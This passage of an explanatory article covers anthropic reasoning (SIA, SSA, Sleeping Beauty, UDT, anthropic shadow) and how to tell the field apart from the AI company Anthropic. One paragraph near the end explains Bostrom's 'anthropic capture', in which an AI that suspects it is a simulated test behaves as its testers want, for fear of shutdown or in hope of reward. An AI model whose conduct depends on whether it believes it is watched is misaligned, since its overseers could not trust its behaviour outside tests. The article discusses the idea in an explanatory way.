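Burock rejects that reason. If a pack of five wolves and a pack of ten share a forest and you spot a wolf at random, it probably belongs to the larger pack. But if the forest has only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and someone has promised to show you a wolf, you learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing one. Burock thinks the philosopher's case is like the second, because only one universe exists and you were bound to observe yourself in it.

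The comparison works only if something guarantees that you will exist, as the set-up in the forest guarantees that you will see a wolf. No physical theory guarantees that *you* will exist in whichever universe is real. A supporter of SIA can say that you might not have existed, and that a universe with more people gave you more chances to exist. Beauty's case is harder for SIA because she was certain to wake. Carlsmith answers that she should think of herself as this particular waking, which might never have happened, and not as a person who was going to wake anyway. Much of the disagreement between halfers and thirders is about whether that is a reasonable way to think.

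### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Some people on LessWrong concluded that the question about belief was the wrong one. A dilemma in Yudkowsky's "Outlawing Anthropics" shows why. In one version, there are twenty copies of an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If a coin lands heads, eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. Everyone in a green room is then offered a joint bet that creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, with a penalty if their answers differ.

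Before the experiment, the bet has an expected result of ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1 paperclip. But a copy that wakes in a green room should raise its credence in heads to 90%, which makes the expected result 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. It therefore accepts a bet that it previously wanted every copy to refuse. Changing from SSA to SIA doesn't help, because there are twenty copies whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both rules give 90%.

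The copies' mistake is that each one uses the number of green rooms to set its credence and then counts the whole payoff as its own. On heads, a copy is one of eighteen making the decision, and on tails it is one of two. If it counts only its share of the payoff, the expected result is 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so it refuses the bet.

Dai's UDT, in which an agent chooses a policy before any evidence arrives, reaches the same answer more directly. The policy of accepting the bet scores −1 when judged before anyone wakes, so the copies refuse. Dai had set out the idea a few weeks earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, by asking how an AI should choose an output when it has its own source code and a record of everything it has observed.

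Armstrong applies this approach to Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket for a price p that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. On heads she buys once and loses p. On tails she buys twice and gains 1 − p each time. If she cares about the total over all her wakings, the expected value of buying is

½ × (−p) + ½ × 2(1 − p) = 1 − 3p/2

so she should pay up to 2/3. If she cares about the average per waking, the second ticket adds nothing and the expected value is ½ − p, so she should pay up to 1/2. These prices match the credences in tails under SIA and SSA, but she has used only the ordinary probability of a fair coin.

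The apparent dispute about evidence becomes one about values, and the same holds for the Presumptuous Philosopher. If the philosophers care about their total winnings, they should bet on the larger universe at almost any price, since a trillion times as many of them would collect there. If they care about the average, they should bet at even odds. Armstrong also concludes that the Doomsday argument gives no reason to fear extinction beyond the ordinary evidence. Selfish agents are less straightforward, because someone with copies can be selfish in several senses that lead to different decisions.

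One commenter on LessWrong objected that UDT "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". Someone who went through many copying experiments would remember some frequency of results, and the commenter thought there must be a fact about which frequency to expect. Dai answered with a case in which a person is one of three identical copies in every round, and each copy guesses whether it has the label A. Correct guesses earn cake for a further copy, and only the person labelled A survives to the next round. The survivor remembers being A every time, yet guessing "not A" earns twice as much cake. The commenter replied that killing observers to change the frequency was cheating. Dai's example shows that remembered frequencies can be a poor guide to action, but it doesn't settle what the person should expect to see next.

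There is also a defence of updating on one's own existence. It starts from a problem that arises when Beauty wants the highest total and combines SIA with evidential decision theory (EDT), which tells her to choose the option that would be the best news. If she buys a ticket now, that is evidence that she also buys one at the other waking, so she counts both. Under causal decision theory she counts only the ticket in front of her, because she can't affect the other purchase. The most she will pay depends on both choices:

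| Credence in tails | Counts one ticket (causal) | Counts both tickets (evidential) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, under SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3, under SIA | 2/3 | 4/5 |

On Sunday she would have wanted to pay no more than 2/3. With SIA and EDT she will buy at 0.75 and lose an average of 0.125 per run. The table also illustrates Armstrong's point that nobody can infer Beauty's credence from her bets, since two different combinations give 2/3.

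Critics take this loss as a reason for followers of EDT to give up SIA. The LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that beliefs about the coin would then depend on a person's decision theory, and even on how much they care about other people, whereas the case for updating should rest on evidence alone. The post also argues that a plan that looks best from an earlier point of view does not bind someone who never occupied that point of view. This second reply is more convincing in cosmology, where nobody could plan before learning that they existed, than it is for Beauty, who could have made a commitment on Sunday.

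### Where the dispute stands

Philosophers have not converged on an answer to the Sleeping Beauty question. The newest large survey, Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that only 429 people answered the question, while 702 skipped it or were not familiar enough with it. Of those who answered, 28% favoured one third and 19% favoured one half. The other 54%, including the undecided, chose neither.

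Burock thinks the whole method is "probabilistically and theoretically incoherent". He replaces the people in the jackets example with red and blue balls and finds that the puzzle remains. He concludes that the difficulty comes from assigning probabilities when nobody has specified how the selection works, and not from anything special about observers. He argues that supporters can't count first-person points of view from outside if these are something beyond the physical facts, and that ordinary statistics is enough if they are physical. He calls the method implicitly dualist because it seems to need both assumptions. Like Azhar and Linnemann, he doubts that a physical theory can assign a probability to a statement about observers.

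The example with the balls shows that the problem is general but doesn't solve it, because someone holding a red ball still has to decide how likely they were to be holding it. The charge of dualism also doesn't apply to some versions of the method. Brewer and colleagues say that a reference class doesn't have to involve consciousness, and that one could reason the same way about a rock.

Their main application is to life on other planets. Alice might start with equal credence in every order of magnitude for the rate at which life begins on suitable planets. If she then updated only on the fact that someone with her memories exists, she could conclude from a prison cell, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate is above one in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues regard this as another instance of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Once they include the random draw, Alice's existence rules out only rates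 so low that observers would probably not exist anywhere. With a million suitable planets, that means rates well below one in a million. They also find that life could be very rare even though it began early on Earth, perhaps half a billion years after the planet formed.

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that if life is rare among possible histories, its existence supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world. Suppose that only one possible history in a billion contains life. If only one history is real, life is a billion-to-one accident, but if all of them are real, life is certain to exist somewhere. Baxter concludes the same about any other theory that gives life enough chances to arise.

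Baxter states that the argument treats the existence of life as evidence, rather than taking it for granted before weighing the theories. Brewer and colleagues do the same when they count the chance that no observers would exist against a theory. The harder problem is that quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight, and the branches with life would have a tiny total weight. Baxter admits that many-worlds would explain every freak result too easily if happening in some branch were always enough to explain a result. The proposed answer is that the weights govern what an observer should expect to see, not whether observers exist. But in Bostrom's radiation example, the bare fact that somebody recorded 2.7 kelvin could not decide between the theories, and Baxter has to explain why the bare fact that life exists somewhere is better evidence.

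## Anthropic the company, and how to tell the two words apart

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models and publishes AI safety research. It is unrelated to these disputes. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in early 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with some legal protection from its shareholders if it puts its public mission ahead of their returns.

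### Where the company's name comes from

The most direct statement about the name comes from outside the company. The Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* (2024), a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, describes the name as "a nod to humanity" and a reminder of the company's mission to make sure that AI helps people and society flourish. The foundation gave Amodei a fellowship in 2007, and the profile quotes him several times, but the explanation of the name is in the foundation's words, not his.

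*Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) is a Future of Life Institute podcast interview of about two hours, recorded about a year after the company began. The interviewer asked Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, why they had started Anthropic but not why they had chosen the name, and neither of them explained it. The interview still gives the foundation's account some indirect support, because Daniela Amodei twice described the aim as building reliable AI systems with "humans at the center of them", and the foundation used almost the same words in the heading above its remark about the name.

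Some secondary accounts say instead that the name refers to the anthropic principle, but this claim is unsupported, since neither the profile nor the interview mentions the principle. It is plausible, because Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and told the interviewer that many of the founders came from physics, where they could easily have met the term.

Etymology can't settle the question, because both names go back to the same Greek word. DomainGang's *Wrote a book about domains?*, from a blog about the trade in web addresses, connects the company's name with *anthropos*, "human being", which would be correct whatever the founders had in mind. "Anthropic" is also an ordinary, if uncommon, adjective meaning "human" or "relating to humans". Soil scientists, for instance, use it for surface layers that people have altered. If the foundation is right, the company's name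 is closer to this plain sense than to Carter's. Carter came to regret the word because it suggests mankind, but the company apparently wanted that suggestion.

### Confusion on the forums and elsewhere

Readers encounter both words most often on LessWrong and related sites, where many of the same people discuss both the company and observation selection effects. LessWrong labels its tag for posts about the company "Anthropic (org)"; without "(org)", the names of the two tags would differ by one letter. *Anthropic (org)*, by Ruby and Multicore, describes the company in one line and then adds, "Not to be confused with anthropics." The Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, has a slightly longer description, also titled *Anthropic (org)*, by Dakara, Multicore and colleagues, which keeps the warning.

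Someone on the EA Forum confused the two words. A copy of the forum's "Anthropics" page from 29 May 2026 lists "Reflections on Anthropic and EA" first, a post the user abrahamrowe had published 19 days earlier. The title is evidently about the company, since the adjective "anthropic" would need a noun after it. Perhaps whoever added the tag typed the company's name and accepted the nearest match.

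The list was sorted by score, which made the mistake conspicuous. The mistagged post, which was about the company, came first with 396 points, and Holden Karnofsky's "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild" came second with 222. Below them were seven years of posts about the Fermi paradox, the Doomsday argument and similar topics. A newcomer who wanted to learn about observation selection effects and began with the most popular post would have read about the company instead.

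Someone else used the company's name to deceive people, through a web address that consisted of the name and the word "search" and led to an imitation of the company's website. The company, which had held a United States trademark in ANTHROPIC since September 2024, complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization's service for settling disputes over web addresses. In January 2026 the panelist in *Anthropic, PBC v. Host Master, Njalla Okta LLC* ordered the address's owner, who had not replied, to hand it over.

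Someone who used a web address containing the word "anthropic" to write about observers and probabilities should have a good defence against a similar complaint. The panelist found the disputed address confusingly similar to the trademark because the trademark was still recognisable in it, and the same would be true of almost any address that contains the word. But a complainant also has to show that the owner has no legitimate interest in the address and registered and used it in bad faith. The imitation website established both in this case, whereas fair or noncommercial use counts as a legitimate interest under the rules.

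### Phrases with two readings

The final s distinguishes the noun "anthropics" from the company's name, but the adjective "anthropic" is spelled the same as the name. Because the name can also modify a noun, several established phrases now have a second possible meaning.

| Phrase | Older meaning | Possible meaning with the company's name |
|---|---|---|
| anthropic principle | Carter's rule about what observers can expect to see | A principle that the company gives its models to follow |
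| anthropic reasoning | Drawing conclusions from one's existence or position as an observer | How the company's models reason, or why the company made a decision |
| anthropic bias | The distortion that an observation selection effect causes in evidence | A bias in the company's models, or in favour of the company |
| anthropic shadow | A gap in the record of past catastrophes, because the worst ones leave nobody to record them | The company's effect on smaller competitors |
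| anthropic capture | Influence over an AI that comes from its belief that it may be in a simulation | The company's influence over those who regulate it |
| anthropic decision theory | Armstrong's method for choosing an action in such problems without first settling the probabilities | How the company's models make choices |

Someone who knew only the company could naturally take "anthropic principle" to mean one of the company's own principles. According to the Hertz Foundation, Anthropic was the first to use Constitutional AI, a method in which developers give a language model a set of principles to discourage harmful answers. Such a reader might expect Bostrom's 2002 chapter "Anthropic Principles" to list them.

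"Anthropic bias" has a third possible meaning, a bias towards human beings, though that is usually called "anthropocentric" bias. Anthropomorphism is a separate idea, the habit of treating things that aren't human as if they were. Dario Amodei used that word in the 2022 interview, when he warned against the habit while discussing whether a language model can lie.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom introduced "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper on the risk of human extinction. In a simple example of the effect, life has begun on 200 planets. A large asteroid hits half of them, and nine times in ten the impact prevents observers from evolving. Observers then appear on the 100 planets that escaped and on 10 of those that were hit. If they all study their planets' histories, only 10 in 110, or about 9%, will find a large impact, although the true rate was 50%.

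The phrase is common on the EA Forum, where two of the posts under "Anthropics" are called "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" and "Against Anthropic Shadow". One reason to doubt the shadow is that survival is itself evidence of safety. In a safe world, there are no impacts and observers evolve on all 200 planets. If you take your existence for granted, finding no impact in your planet's past favours the safe world over the dangerous one by only 1.1 to 1, because 100 of the 110 planets with observers in the dangerous world also have a clean record. If you count your existence as evidence, as SIA recommends, it favours the safe world by 2 to 1, because the safe world has twice as many planets with both observers and a clean record. You would also get 2 to 1 if impacts never prevented observers from evolving, so under SIA there is no shadow to correct for in this case. Whether to correct for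 a shadow therefore depends partly on the dispute between SSA and SIA.

Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI can't tell whether it is in the real world or in a simulation built to test it. If it expects 99 simulated systems like itself for every real one, it may conclude that it is 99% likely to be simulated. It then has a reason to do what the people running the simulation would want, in case they reward it or shut it down. The simulations don't have to exist, as long as the AI thinks they might. The capture is "anthropic" because the AI is reasoning about which of many similar observers it is.

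### Telling the words apart

The simplest clue is the date of the text. The company did not exist before 2021, so in anything written earlier the word has one of its older meanings, even when it is capitalized, as in Yudkowsky's "the Anthropic principle" of 1999.

In later writing, "Anthropic" with a capital in the middle of a sentence usually means the company. The LessWrong title "My understanding of Anthropic strategy" is clear because it capitalises only the first word and the name. But the capital doesn't help at the start of a sentence, or in the many titles that have capitals throughout. A reader could think the EA Forum post "A Pin and a Balloon: Anthropic Fragility Increases Chances of Runaway Global Warming" is about the company. It is about observation selection effects and the idea that the climate may be more fragile than its long history suggests.

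A lowercase "a" isn't conclusive either, because people often leave out capitals in quick comments and web addresses rarely have any. The address of the Alignment Forum's page about the company, for example, is in lowercase.

The final s is a more reliable sign, because the company's name doesn't have one. But its possessive does, and people forget apostrophes. The list of topics that the Future of Life Institute published with its interview includes "Is Anthropics research strategy a form of prosaic alignment?", which is about whether the company works on AI systems similar to those that already exist. Other entries in the list have the apostrophe. In speech, "Anthropic's" and "anthropics" sound the same.

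Grammar often helps tell the words apart when spelling doesn't. The company's name can be the subject of a sentence on its own, as in "Anthropic is hiring", while the adjective normally needs a noun after it. The name of the field takes a singular verb, like "physics", so "anthropics is difficult" can only be about the field. These differences help in speech as well as in writing, but not when a noun follows the word, as in all the phrases in the table.

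The remaining clue is the topic. A remark about salaries, investors or a new model is almost certainly about the company, and one about birth ranks or other universes is about anthropics. But human extinction is a major topic for both. Dario Amodei said in the interview that a possible threat to humanity from AI partly motivated the company's work, and Daniela Amodei said that some employees identified as effective altruists. Writers on anthropics have discussed extinction since the Doomsday argument, often on the same forums. "Anthropic capture" is even harder to place, because even its older meaning is about AI, and researchers could look for it in the company's own models.

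The sentence "Anthropic arguments about extinction are weaker than they seem" could be a criticism of the Doomsday argument or of the company's public statements. The first word would be capitalized either way, it has no final "s" to identify the field, and the subject fits both readings. In print, a writer can use "arguments from anthropics" for the field and "Anthropic's arguments" for the company. The company can also be identified by LessWrong's "(org)" in a label or as "Anthropic, PBC" in a formal document, and the Twitter account that Daniela Amodei named in the interview ends in "AI". In a talk, where nobody can hear an apostrophe, "the company Anthropic" and "observation selection effects" are safer.
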